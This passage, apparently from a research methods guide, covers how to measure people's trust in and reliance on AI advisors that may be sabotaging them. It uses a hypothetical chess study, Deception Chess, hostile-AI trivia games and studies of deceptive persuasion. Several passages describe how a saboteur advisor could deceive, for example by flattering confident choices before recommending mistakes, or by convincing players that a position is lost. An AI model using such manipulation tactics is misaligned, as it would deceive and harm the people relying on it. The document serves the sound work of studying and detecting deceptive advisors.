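Verification time can mislead in the same way. Participants whose aid would also carry out the repair spent less time before ordering the repair than those whose aid only offered a diagnosis. But they opened just as much of the necessary evidence on the simpler faults. They skipped more steps only on the most complex faults, which took the most work to check.

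People may also check less because they are busy. The students had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when they must also attend to other tasks. A chess clock could have a similar effect, so a researcher measuring trust in an advisor should give participants plenty of time, or vary the time limit and measure the effect.

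People who check one part of an advisor's work don't necessarily check the rest. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience a diagnostic aid missing alarms during training, and only told the others that failures could happen. The first group kept a better watch for faults the aid failed to report, but they were no better at checking its diagnoses and no less likely to accept wrong ones. A chess player who catches an advisor overlooking a threat may likewise start to look out for threats but still accept its recommended moves.

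For chess, the researcher could give participants a second board to try out moves on, and record what they try. In the hypothetical study, whenever the advice is bad, the opponent has a reply that shows why the recommended move is a mistake. Playing that reply on the second board is equivalent to opening the necessary evidence.

Participant D disagreed with bad advice in 18 positions and switched to it in nine. Suppose the second board gave these results:

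| | Positions | Switched to the bad move |
|---|---|---|
| D tried the opponent's best reply | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| D did not try it | 8 | 6 (75%) |

Trying the reply seems to have protected D, but there are other explanations. D may have checked only moves that already looked suspicious, or found only obvious replies that D would have spotted without a second board. To find out whether checking itself helps, the researcher could remove the second board in a random half of the positions. If participants as a group adopt 50% of the bad advice with the board and 65% without it, having the means to check protects them.

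### Dividing influence among advisors

When several people share an advisor, a researcher can ask each of them how much say it should have. Musaffar and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used this method with 25 teams of three students. In each of 25 trivia rounds, every player answered a question alone and then saw the AI's answer. After a discussion, each player divided a fixed number of "influence points" among the team members, including the AI. The team scored the points given to members with the right answer, and everyone then learned the answer.

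For example, if a player with 100 points gives 40 to the AI and 20 to each person, and only the AI and one person are right, the player adds 60 points to the team's score. Players therefore have a reason to give the AI points only when they expect it to be right. The researcher also gets a number from every player in every round, which can show gradual changes in reliance that a yes-or-no record of who followed the advice would miss.

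The AI was right 75% of the time during the first ten rounds and then, without warning, turned hostile for the remaining 15. Musaffar and colleagues tested two versions of the hostile AI. Under both, players tended to give its answers fewer points as the rounds went on, but the trend was clear for one version (p < 0.001) and weak for the other. Team scores also fell below their level in the first ten rounds under both versions, though one of the drops could have been chance (p = 0.12). Players learned to distrust the AI, but only after it had done considerable harm. They did not learn to give more points to their best teammate or fewer to their worst.

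Tiredness is probably not the main reason for the lower scores. Teams chose a similar mix of easy and hard questions before and after the AI turned hostile, and accuracy on each kind of question hardly fell. But tiredness can't be ruled out, because no team had an honest AI for all 25 rounds.

The points are harder to interpret. To maximize their expected score, a player should give all 100 points to whichever member is most likely to be right. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the best teammate has a 50% chance, giving the AI everything earns 60 on average, while giving the AI 40 and the teammate 60 earns 54. One player might therefore give the AI 100 points and another 40, even if both trust it equally, because the second is more cautious or hasn't thought it through.

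Points can also reflect people's view of the answer more than their trust in the advisor. The researchers tracked the points given to the AI's answer. When the AI lied, it backed a wrong answer that a strong human player had also given, so people may have given some of those points because they had confidence in that player. A researcher can avoid this by separately analysing the rounds in which nobody else agreed with the AI.

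Players gave the AI more points on harder questions, which Musaffar and colleagues describe as over-reliance. In the opening rounds, however, players answered 55% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones correctly, while the AI was 75% accurate overall. If the AI was equally accurate at every level of difficulty, relying on it more for hard questions was sensible until it turned hostile.

### Handing over the decision

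Participants can also let the AI make part of the decision. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied this with hand-and-brain chess, in which two partners share each move. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a legal move for a piece of that type. Partners normally keep the same role all game, but here the human chose a role every turn and the AI took the other.

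The 21 players came from a chess club and were rated between 400 and 2200. Their partner was a version of Maia rated 1500, though they didn't know how strong it was. The players made more than 1,100 decisions about whether to keep their role or switch, and they mostly kept it. Before switching, they tended to look more widely around the screen, and the moves after a switch were worse on average.

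In both roles, the player decides one half of the move and the AI the other, so neither role is simply keeping control or giving it up. Many players felt that naming the piece gave them more control, even though the AI then made the move. *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, Yang's earlier account based on eight players, describes some who let the AI name the piece when they were unsure or had too many options, and others who named it themselves to reduce the risk. Players can therefore choose the same role out of trust, doubt or just a wish to have fewer moves to consider.

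The worse moves after a switch are also hard to interpret, because players switched more often in complicated positions, according to Yang, and people make more mistakes in such positions whether they switch or not. Where players look is also only a weak clue to whether they will switch. Nargund and colleagues trained a program to predict switches from players' gaze and the state of the game, and it scored 0.56 on a scale where random guessing would score 0.39 and perfect prediction 1.

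Yang also found that players did not always lose trust when the AI made an unexpected move. Some took it as a sign that the AI understood the position better than they did. Researchers studying sabotage should look out for this reaction, because it means a suspicious move can increase trust in the advisor.

A clearer measure of delegation is to let participants hand over the whole move before they have seen what the advisor would play:

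delegation rate = moves handed over unseen / moves that the participant could have handed over

Handing over a move unseen is riskier than getting advice on it, because the participant can no longer reject a bad move. Suppose D delegates 12 of the 40 moves, and the advisor plays the tempting mistake in six of them. D ends up with all six mistakes. When D saw the advice first, D's final choice matched 55% of the bad recommendations, so D would have made only three or four mistakes in six typical positions.

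People may also delegate because they are tired, want to finish sooner or would rather not be responsible for a mistake. The researcher can remove the motive to finish sooner by making participants wait the same time for the next position whether or not they delegate.

### Managing without the advisor

Participants who depend on an advisor may do very well while they have it. *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers involved, gives the example of a 12-week chess training programme. More than 200 students received automatic tips from an AI at important moments, and a randomly chosen group could also ask for help whenever they liked by clicking a button.

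During training games, students with a button for AI help played better at first, though the others eventually caught up. After 12 weeks, students with the button had improved by 30% in tests without AI help, compared with 64% for those without it. A researcher who looked only at the training games would have concluded that the button did no harm.

The number of requests gave some warning. Students with the button asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game by the last. They knew they were relying on the AI too much, but their use kept increasing. The average could also have risen without anyone changing their habits, because these students completed 24% fewer training games than the others, and those who gave up early may have been the ones who seldom asked for help. Following the same students from week to week would show whether individuals came to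 ask for help more often.

Playing fewer games also means less practice, which may explain part of the gap in learning. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the type of problem also mattered. The harm came from asking for help with problems that were difficult but within the student's ability, while asking about very easy or very hard ones made little difference. Two students who ask for help equally often could therefore lose very different amounts of skill, so researchers should record how difficult each position was for the person who asked.

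Withdrawing advice can have an effect within a single game. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, play full games. In some, an AI revealed the best move at critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments as important, and in the rest it gave no help.

Players who learned the best move played better at that point. On the moves that followed, without the AI, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who had received only a warning improved less at the critical moment but also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better overall than none, so the final results would not have revealed the worse play after each recommendation.

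Poulidis and colleagues think the advice interrupted players' thinking and made them put in less effort. Another possible explanation is that the best move led to positions that these players found hard to handle. To separate the explanations, a researcher could give the resulting positions to other players of the same strength who had received no advice. If they do just as badly, the positions are the cause. Either way, a saboteur could do damage by recommending an excellent move that the participant doesn't understand and then giving no further advice.

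Practice can hide a loss of skill, so a small decline may represent a larger loss if everyone else improved over the same period. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students managed a life-support system alone again after three periods with an aid. Those whose aid had left the repairs to them controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse. The researchers call this evidence weak, and the groups showed no such difference in how accurately they diagnosed faults.

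The hypothetical study could include the same kind of test by adding ten positions without advice at the beginning and ten of equal difficulty at the end. A comparison group would have no advisor at any point. Suppose these were the shares of best moves:

| | First ten positions | Main 40 positions | Last ten positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the advisor in the main positions | 50% | 58% | 49% |
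| Without an advisor | 50% | 53% | 56% |

The advisor seems helpful during the main part of the session, when participants who have it score five points higher than those who don't. Once it is gone, they score seven points lower than the other group. A researcher who looked only at the advisor group's scores would see a one-point drop and probably ignore it.

When the advisor is hostile, a gap like this can also arise because participants have learned from its bad advice. After watching it recommend 20 tempting mistakes, they may think such moves are good and play worse on their own, even if they never depended on it. The researcher can check by including, among the last ten positions, some that invite the same kinds of mistake and some that don't. If participants do worse only in the positions that invite those mistakes, they have probably learned to make them from the advisor. Doing worse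 in both kinds of position suggests that they had stopped thinking for themselves.

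## Asking what participants believe about the advisor

The behaviours described so far do not show what a participant thinks of the advisor. A participant who hands over a move may believe the advisor is loyal, or may suspect it and see no better option. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how people question chatbots' answers in real conversations, notes that records of what users type reveal little about their private beliefs.

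It is hard to infer what people believe from how they behave. *Adjust for Trust* tried to estimate people's trust from their interactions with an AI, but neither simple rules nor trained models could accurately identify when trust was high or low. Even a record that reveals sabotage may not show who suspected it. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) gave language models ten-round records of the trivia game with a hostile AI, including the players' messages and influence points but not the questions. The best model told helpful stretches from hostile ones 82% of the time, but this does not show what any particular player believed.

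Stated beliefs can't replace measures of behaviour either. People don't always know why they followed advice, and some give the answer they think the researcher wants. A participant who follows the advisor's suggestion to play a losing move still loses, even if they say they were suspicious of it.

### Four combinations of belief and behaviour

Suppose the researcher in the hypothetical study asks all 40 participants whether they think the advisor wants them to fail, then compares their answers with how often they switched to its moves:

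| Belief and behaviour | Likely reason | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts and follows | Thinks the advisor is loyal and knows more | 14 |
| Suspects and refuses | Thinks the advice is meant to do harm | 12 |
| Suspects but follows | The position looks lost, or checking costs too much | 9 |
| Trusts but refuses | Prefers their own judgement | 5 |

Nine of the 21 participants who reported suspicion followed the advisor anyway, so a researcher who had only the questionnaire might wrongly conclude that all 21 were safe. A researcher who had only the switch fractions would count 23 followers and might warn them all. A warning could help the 14 who trusted the advisor, but the other nine already suspected it and would gain more from an easier way to check its moves.

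The five participants who trusted the advisor but refused its moves did resist the sabotage. But they would probably have refused a loyal advisor's moves just as readily, so their resistance doesn't show that they judged the advisor well.

Following a suspected saboteur can be sensible in a nearly lost position, but people also follow advice they doubt for more ordinary reasons. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and on students thinking aloud, students complained of AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet relied on it heavily. They had more confidence in human experts but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers.

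### How closely stated trust matches reliance

Some recent studies have compared people's stated trust with their reliance on advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, people rated their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems, once they had learned the correct answer. The researchers compared each rating with how the person responded to the next recommendation, if they initially disagreed with it. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times.

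Across three versions of the task, the correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. These figures overstate how well trust predicts individual decisions, because the researchers averaged the decisions at each trust rating before calculating the correlation. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30% at a rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, and people use every rating equally often. The correlation would be 1 for the averages but only about 0.25 for individual decisions.

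Combining groups of people can also give a misleading picture of how trust relates to reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, trust in the AI had a correlation of 0.43 with following its recommendations across all participants. But within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation, the correlation was negative. It was −0.35 in two groups and −0.17 in the third, where the result could have been due to chance. This can happen if groups with higher average trust followed the AI more, while the more trusting people within each group followed it less.

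The correlations may be negative because suspicious participants checked the evidence and found that the AI was right. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Such a participant agrees with the AI without relying on it much, so researchers comparing trust with behaviour should look at checking as well as agreement.

Trust ratings can also miss differences in behaviour. Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to follow the model in a real situation. Among participants who were told the correct answers, those whose model had been right in all four opening conversations rated it 4.1 out of 7, and those whose model had been right in only two rated it 3.9. But the first group adopted the model's final answer 95% of the time and the second 80%, though with about 40 people in each group this difference was not quite statistically significant.

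### Choosing the questions

Researchers usually measure what participants believe about an advisor with a questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments and found that five used the Trust in Automation questionnaire and four used another rating of perceived trust. The Trust in Automation questionnaire covers six things: the system's reliability and competence, its predictability, the user's familiarity with it, the developers' intentions, the user's general readiness to trust, and overall trust in automation.

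Averaging the ratings of the advisor's competence and intentions gives a poor measure of suspicion. A saboteur has to be competent to choose its bad moves well, so a participant who has recognized the sabotage might rate it 7 for competence and 1 for intentions. The average of 4 would look neutral. The researcher should report the ratings of intentions separately.

Asking for a probability is better still: "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that the advisor wants you to lose?" This distinguishes hostility from incompetence, and the researcher can compare the answer with the truth. The researcher should ask separately how often the advisor makes mistakes.

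The researcher also needs a comparison group with an honest advisor, because people will report some suspicion of almost anyone when asked. In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants whose model was consistently wrong rated the likelihood of deliberate deception at 5.9 out of 7. They seem less perceptive given that participants whose model had been right in its first four conversations still gave a rating of 4.2.

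With several advisors, the researcher can ask the participant to guess which one is hostile. Asking them to divide 100% among the advisors, according to how likely each is to be hostile, is more informative because a guess alone doesn't show how confident they are.

Two other questions help to explain individual decisions. Researchers can ask participants how confident they are in each move, before and after the advice, which shows influence that the switch fraction misses. They can also ask participants to estimate their chance of winning, as Miller and colleagues suggest, to identify positions where following a probable enemy makes sense. They should ask for this estimate before showing the advice, because a saboteur could persuade the participant that a level position is lost and that only a desperate gamble could save the game.

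### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what turned out to be true:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the statement is true, so a participant who scores above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50%.

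Alex, the player who won the first game of Deception Chess, put 70% on Aphyer being the honest advisor. One of the three advisors had already confessed to lying, so Alex was choosing between two people, and his answer can be treated as a yes-or-no forecast. Aphyer was a deceiver, so the score is

(0.70 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.49

which is nearly twice as bad as 0.25. If Aphyer had been honest, Alex would have scored 0.09. Max, who lost the second game, put 90% on the right person when he learned that there was a second liar, and scored 0.01.

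Some forecasters add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score. *Deception Chess* reports that Alex averaged 0.41 over 32 other forecasts, but doesn't say which version it used. Without the doubling, 0.41 would be worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. But Alex described himself as regularly underconfident, and an underconfident forecaster should beat 0.25, so the figure is probably doubled. Researchers should state which version they used.

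Paying participants according to their Brier score gives them a reason to answer honestly. If someone's real belief is *q* and they report *p*, their expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>2</sup> = (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A participant who is 70% sure expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

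One forecast is weak evidence of how good a person's judgement is. Someone who is right to be 70% sure will still be wrong three times in ten, and will score 0.49 each time. Averaging over many participants helps only if some of them have a friendly advisor. If every advisor is hostile, a participant can get the best score by answering "100% hostile" without looking at the board.

The hypothetical study has the same script for everyone, so it is better to ask about individual recommendations. After each final choice, participants could state the chance that the advised move was a mistake. Half the recommendations are bad, so always answering 50% would again score 0.25. Suppose participant D says 30% for every good recommendation and 40% for every bad one. D's average score is

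(0.30<sup>2</sup> + 0.60<sup>2</sup>) / 2 = 0.225

so D can tell good advice from bad, but only slightly.

### Advisors who agree with the participant

People who never learn the right answers still form opinions of their advisors. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) studied how these opinions form in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. In three experiments, participants briefly saw two boxes of dots, chose the one they thought held more and said how sure they were. A virtual advisor with a photograph and a recorded voice then gave its opinion, and participants could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people answered correctly about 70% of the time without advice. About half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others received no feedback on individual answers.

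Every second block, participants rated the advisors from 1 to 50 on qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness. The researchers also measured each advisor's influence by how far its opinion shifted participants' confidence, so they could compare participants' stated trust with their behaviour.

In the first experiment, the advisors' opinions were independent of the participant's. People put more trust in the more accurate advisors, and feedback made no reliable difference. This is possible because agreement is a clue to accuracy. If the participant is right with probability *a* and the advisor with probability *b*, they agree with probability

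*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

When *a* is 0.7, an advisor who is right 60% of the time agrees with the participant 54% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time agrees 62% of the time.

Agreement is an unreliable clue when the advisor's opinion depends on the participant's. An advisor that is never wrong would agree with this participant only 70% of the time, while one that repeated the participant's answers would agree every time, so anyone who judged advisors by agreement alone would prefer the second.

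The second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. Without feedback, people's ratings depended on how often an advisor agreed with them and not on how often it was right. Accurate advisors did have more influence on people's behaviour, but this effect was weak (p = 0.05) and the ratings did not show it.

In the third experiment, all the advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant 58% of the time. They differed in when they agreed:

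| Advisor | Agreed when the participant was right and confident | Agreed when the participant was right but unsure | Agreed when the participant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the participant's bias | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Unbiased | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Opposes the participant's bias | 60% | 80% | 30% |

("Bias" is only a label for these patterns of agreement. The researchers didn't give anyone a bias.)

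With feedback, people gave the most trust to the advisor that opposed their bias and the least to the one that shared it. This makes sense, because the opposing advisor supported them when they were right but unsure. Without feedback, they gave the most trust to the advisor that shared their bias. Pescetelli and Yeung think people use their own confidence in place of the missing feedback. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer will give an advisor who disagrees only a 20% chance of being right.

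The evidence is fairly thin. The analysis covered only 48 people. Without feedback, they rated the advisor that shared their bias reliably higher than the unbiased one. They also rated it higher than the advisor with the opposing bias, but that difference was not reliable. The advisors' influence followed much the same pattern as the ratings, which makes the result more convincing.

This suggests that a saboteur would benefit from flattery. It can praise the moves that the participant already feels sure of, which usually does little to hinder the sabotage, and wait to recommend a mistake until the participant is unsure. By then the participant trusts it and has no strong opinion to weigh against its advice. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, although this may be partly because the models flattered people who were already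 changing their minds.

Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had no reason to suspect hostility, and people who do might take constant agreement as a warning. The hypothetical study could test this, since nobody learns the answers until the end. In an extra set of positions, the advisor would praise a random half of participants for every initial choice they made with high confidence. The flattery has worked if that half then rates the advisor as less likely to be hostile and adopts more of its bad moves.

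### Whether asking creates suspicion

A participant who had never thought of sabotage may start looking for it when a researcher asks how likely it is. Repeated questions could also make people act more consistently with their stated beliefs, since someone who has just called the advisor trustworthy may feel awkward about rejecting the next move it suggests.

The simplest remedy is to ask at the end. Jones and colleagues asked about deliberate deception only after the last conversation, so the question couldn't affect the choices they were measuring. But participants then have to remember what they believed earlier, and their answers may mostly reflect the last few moves. Late questions also can't show when suspicion began. In the first game of Deception Chess, the organiser forgot to tell the players that he would ask them to identify the liars. By the time he asked, one of the liars had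 confessed, which made the question easier.

Another remedy is to ask only a random half of participants during the session and everyone at the end. Suppose the switch fractions in the hypothetical study average 45% among the 20 people who estimate the chance of sabotage after every tenth position, and 57% among the 20 who answer only at the end. The best estimate is that asking lowered reliance by 12 percentage points. But if individual switch fractions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points. With groups this small, finding no significant difference wouldn't show that asking was harmless.

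Wording and timing can reduce the problem. The researcher can start with an open question, such as "What did you make of the advisor?", and mention sabotage only afterwards. Any question during the session should come after the participant's final choice on a move, so that it can't affect that move, though it may still affect later ones. Participants in the hypothetical study have already read in the instructions that the advisor may be hostile, so asking probably adds little suspicion. In a study of sabotage that participants don't suspect, the researcher should wait until after the last move to ask.

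## Working out how much reliance was justified

To judge whether a participant relied on the advisor too much or too little, a researcher has to work out what a sensible person with the same information would have done. Knowing how often the participant switched, and even what they believed, isn't enough. Participant D, for example, adopted the advice in 57% of disagreements, which is far too often if the advisor is usually wrong and not often enough if it is nearly always right.

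In the final conversation of the feedback experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model always argued against the participant's first answer, and it was right about half the time whatever its earlier record. Participants whose model had been right four times out of four adopted its false answers 96% of the time. This was reasonable given what they knew, because they felt unsure of their own answer and the model had a perfect record. Participants whose model had been right twice adopted its false answers 80% of the time. An advisor that is right half the time is about as good as a guess, so they lost little accuracy by following it. The 61% rate among participants whose model had always been wrong is harder to justify, because they had a clear reason to reject its advice.

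### Judging the decision or its result

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld call the usual approach outcome-graded reliance, under which accepting advice was appropriate if the advice turned out to be right. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both outcome-graded. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which accepting advice is appropriate if the advisor could be expected to do better than the person.

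Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, but outcome grading counts this as over-reliance. Identical decisions can also be graded differently. Suppose two loan applicants have identical details, the AI predicts that both will repay, and a bank accepts both predictions. If only one applicant repays, outcome grading counts the bank's reliance as appropriate for that applicant and inappropriate for the other.

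How much a person should rely on an AI depends on what they know. Someone who knows only their own and the AI's past accuracy should always go with whichever has been more accurate, so the pair can't do better than that one alone. To do better, the person needs information about the particular case. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where they know it tends to fail. The AI's recommendation can also help. If an AI almost never raises a false alarm, its user can accept every alarm and check only the cases it marks as safe.

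### Splitting the shortfall in two

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, turns strategy-graded reliance into a calculation. It compares the participant with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the problem, the participant's initial choice and the advice, and must pick one of the two. This decision-maker knows how likely each is to be right in cases like this one, but not which is right this time. The calculation uses five quantities:

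- *B* is the participant's actual score.
- *R*<sub>0</sub>, the rational baseline, is the score from always keeping the initial choice or always following the advice, whichever is higher.
- *R*, the rational benchmark, is the score the rational decision-maker can expect by choosing case by case.
- Δ = *R* − *R*<sub>0</sub> is the most that choosing case by case can add.
- *R*<sub>m</sub> is the best score the rational decision-maker can expect if they must adopt the advice exactly as often as the participant did.

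The shortfall then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*<sub>m</sub>) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*<sub>m</sub> − *B*) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the advice too often or too rarely, as measured by the switch fraction. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

D scored 20 without the advice and 23 with it. D would also have scored 20 by always following the advice, so the baseline is 20. D would have scored 30 by always picking the better move. If that is the benchmark, choosing case by case could have added ten correct moves, and D gained three of them.

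To find out whether D followed the advisor too often, the researcher works out the best score available to someone who switches in exactly 16 of the 28 disagreements, as D did. This person would first switch in the ten positions where the advice was right and D was wrong. The other six switches could all come from the eight positions where both moves were wrong, at no cost. The best score at D's own rate of switching is therefore still 30, and

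reliance loss = (30 − 30) / 10 = 0

discrimination loss = (30 − 23) / 10 = 0.7

So D's whole shortfall comes from poor discrimination. D needs help telling which recommendations to accept, and advice to trust the advisor more or less overall wouldn't provide that.

Other rates of switching would have made a score of 30 impossible:

| Disagreements in which the participant switches (of 28) | Best possible score | Reliance loss |
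|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.6 |
| 10 to 18 | 30 | 0 |
| 24 | 24 | 0.6 |
| 28 | 20 | 1.0 |

The range from 10 to 18 is so wide because the score counts only best moves, and D's switching from one wrong move to another doesn't change it. If the researcher counted centipawns instead, some of those switches would help and others would hurt, and a single rate would usually be best.

The method has two limits. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes the benchmark as a theoretical upper limit for any team of a human and an AI, but this is true only if the participant must choose between the two recommendations. Someone free to play a third move could beat it. Both losses become unstable when Δ is small. If choosing case by case could add only half a correct move, a participant who fell two correct moves short of the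 benchmark would have a total loss of 4.0. The researcher should therefore report the number of correct moves lost as well as the ratios.

### What the rational decision-maker may know

Perfect discrimination is a stricter standard than Guo and colleagues' benchmark. Their decision-maker chooses the option most likely to be right and is sometimes wrong, while a score of 30 requires D to choose correctly whenever either move is right. The two standards coincide only when the available information determines the right answer. In chess it does in principle, because anyone who could calculate far enough would see the best move. But that person wouldn't need an advisor, so it is fairer to give the rational decision-maker only information that a human player could use.

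D's own confidence is one possibility. Suppose D felt sure of the initial choice in half of the 28 disagreements:

| | D right, advice wrong | D wrong, advice right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| D sure | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| D unsure | 2 | 8 | 4 |

A rational decision-maker who knew only this table would keep D's move when D was sure and switch when D was unsure. This gives 8 + 8 correct moves, plus the ten where D and the advisor agreed on the best move, for a total of 26. Switching 16 times instead of 14 would mean switching in two of the positions where D was sure, which costs about 0.86 of a move on average. Then

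reliance loss = 0.86 / 6 ≈ 0.14

discrimination loss = 2.14 / 6 ≈ 0.36

D now seems to have achieved half of the attainable gain instead of 30%, and to have followed the advisor slightly too often. D's behaviour is the same in both calculations, so a researcher who reports these losses has to state what the rational decision-maker was assumed to know.

Real data raise the same difficulty. If every case is different, as with written questions, a researcher can't look up how often the advice was right in identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two versions of the benchmark. The first treats each case as unique, which amounts to perfect discrimination and makes the benchmark too high. For the second, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group and use part of the data to check the result. This makes the benchmark too low, because grouping discards some information.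 D's table has only 28 disagreements, too few for such a check, so the researcher would have to combine the data from all 40 participants.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments, mainly using the stricter version, and report that the other version supported their conclusions. In one experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered LSAT questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People followed it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Almost all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, as with D.

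The second experiment, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, was a poor test because the AI was so much better than the people. Even a rational decision-maker gained almost nothing by consulting the people's answers. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately. Predicting first may therefore bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them tell good advice from bad.

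### Chess players who ignored a master

D follows about the right amount of advice but in the wrong places. Other people can follow too little advice overall. *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) tested 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon. An earlier version circulated in 2024 as *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*.

The players judged who was ahead in 20 positions, and by how much, choosing from four possible evaluations. They answered ten questions, saw an adviser's answers to the same ten and could then revise their own. They did the same for the other ten with a second adviser. One adviser, an International Master, was rated 2335, higher than any of the players, and was right 75% of the time. The other, an unrated casual player, was right 15% of the time, which is worse than guessing. About half of the players knew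 which adviser they had. The rest knew only that it was equally likely to be either. The researchers picked one of each player's 40 answers at random and paid $10 if it was right.

The master's advice raised the share of correct answers by 9.6 percentage points among both the stronger and the weaker half of the players. The researchers worked out how much players could have gained by following an adviser who was right more often than they were and ignoring any other. Under this rule, the stronger players would have gained a further 22.0 points and the weaker ones a further 30.0.

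| | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Before the master's advice | 41.2% | 32.9% |
| After it | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| With the simple rule | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| With perfect discrimination | 83.7% | 81.3% |

The stronger players therefore achieved about 30% of the improvement the rule would have given them, and the weaker players about 24%. Following the rule requires no ability to judge individual answers, yet it would have closed most of the gap between the players' scores and perfect discrimination. Even players who knew the advice came from the master adopted his answer in only about 40% of disagreements.

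The figures of 22.0 and 30.0 probably exaggerate how unreasonable the players were, because they cover only the round with the master's advice. Using them to assess players who didn't know which adviser they had means judging those players by the outcome rather than by what they knew. Following the adviser in both rounds would have earned them 45% on average, with 75% in one round and 15% in the other. The figures for players who knew they had the master are fairer and still large, at 21.1 points for the stronger half and 27.7 for the weaker. The difference between the two halves could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and Bouacida and colleagues note that they had not planned this analysis before seeing the data.

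The result here also depends on the choice of rule. Among players who didn't know which adviser they had, the stronger half fell 23.0 points short of the simple rule in the master's round. They did 5.7 points better than a more cautious rule, which accepts advice only from someone the player knows to be better than themselves.

Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that these players could distinguish good advice from bad. When players disagreed with an unidentified adviser, the weaker half adopted the advice 27% of the time and the stronger half 15%. Rejecting advice this often hurt players when the adviser was an honest master, but it could have been wise if the adviser might have been a saboteur.

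### What a sensible person would believe about a possible saboteur

When the advisor may be hostile, a sensible participant starts with some estimate of how likely it is to be friendly and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the advisor is friendly. A friendly advisor recommends good moves 95% of the time, and a saboteur does so 80% of the time, choosing at random when to recommend a bad one. If participants learn how good each move was, each good recommendation multiplies the odds of friendliness by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. After ten good moves, the odds are

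(0.40 / 0.60) × (0.95 / 0.80)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 3.7

which is a probability of 79%. A bad move multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.20, or a quarter, and brings the probability down to 48%. It would then take about eight more good moves to get back to 79%.

The researcher can compare these figures with what participants say they believe. Someone who is 95% sure of the advisor after ten good moves has become too trusting, and someone who is still 75% sure after the bad move has not reacted enough. The hypothetical study reveals no answers until the end, so participants can revise their beliefs only as far as they can judge the moves themselves.

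The calculation also assumes that a loyal advisor is competent. An honest advisor who is right only 80% of the time would suggest good and bad moves at the same rate as this saboteur. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a mathematical model of people delegating tasks to an AI, therefore treats honesty and ability as separate unknowns.

Even a participant who correctly believes that the advisor is 79% likely to be friendly may have good reason not to follow it. The chance that its next recommendation is bad is

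(0.79 × 0.05) + (0.21 × 0.20) ≈ 8%

Suppose a good recommendation would improve the participant's chance of winning by 3 percentage points, compared with their own move, and a bad one would reduce it by 50. Following then changes the chance of winning by

(0.92 × 3) − (0.08 × 50) ≈ −1.2 points

on average. The participant should refuse, even though the recommendation is 92% likely to be good. At this level of risk, following makes sense only if a bad move would cost less than about 11 times what a good one would gain.

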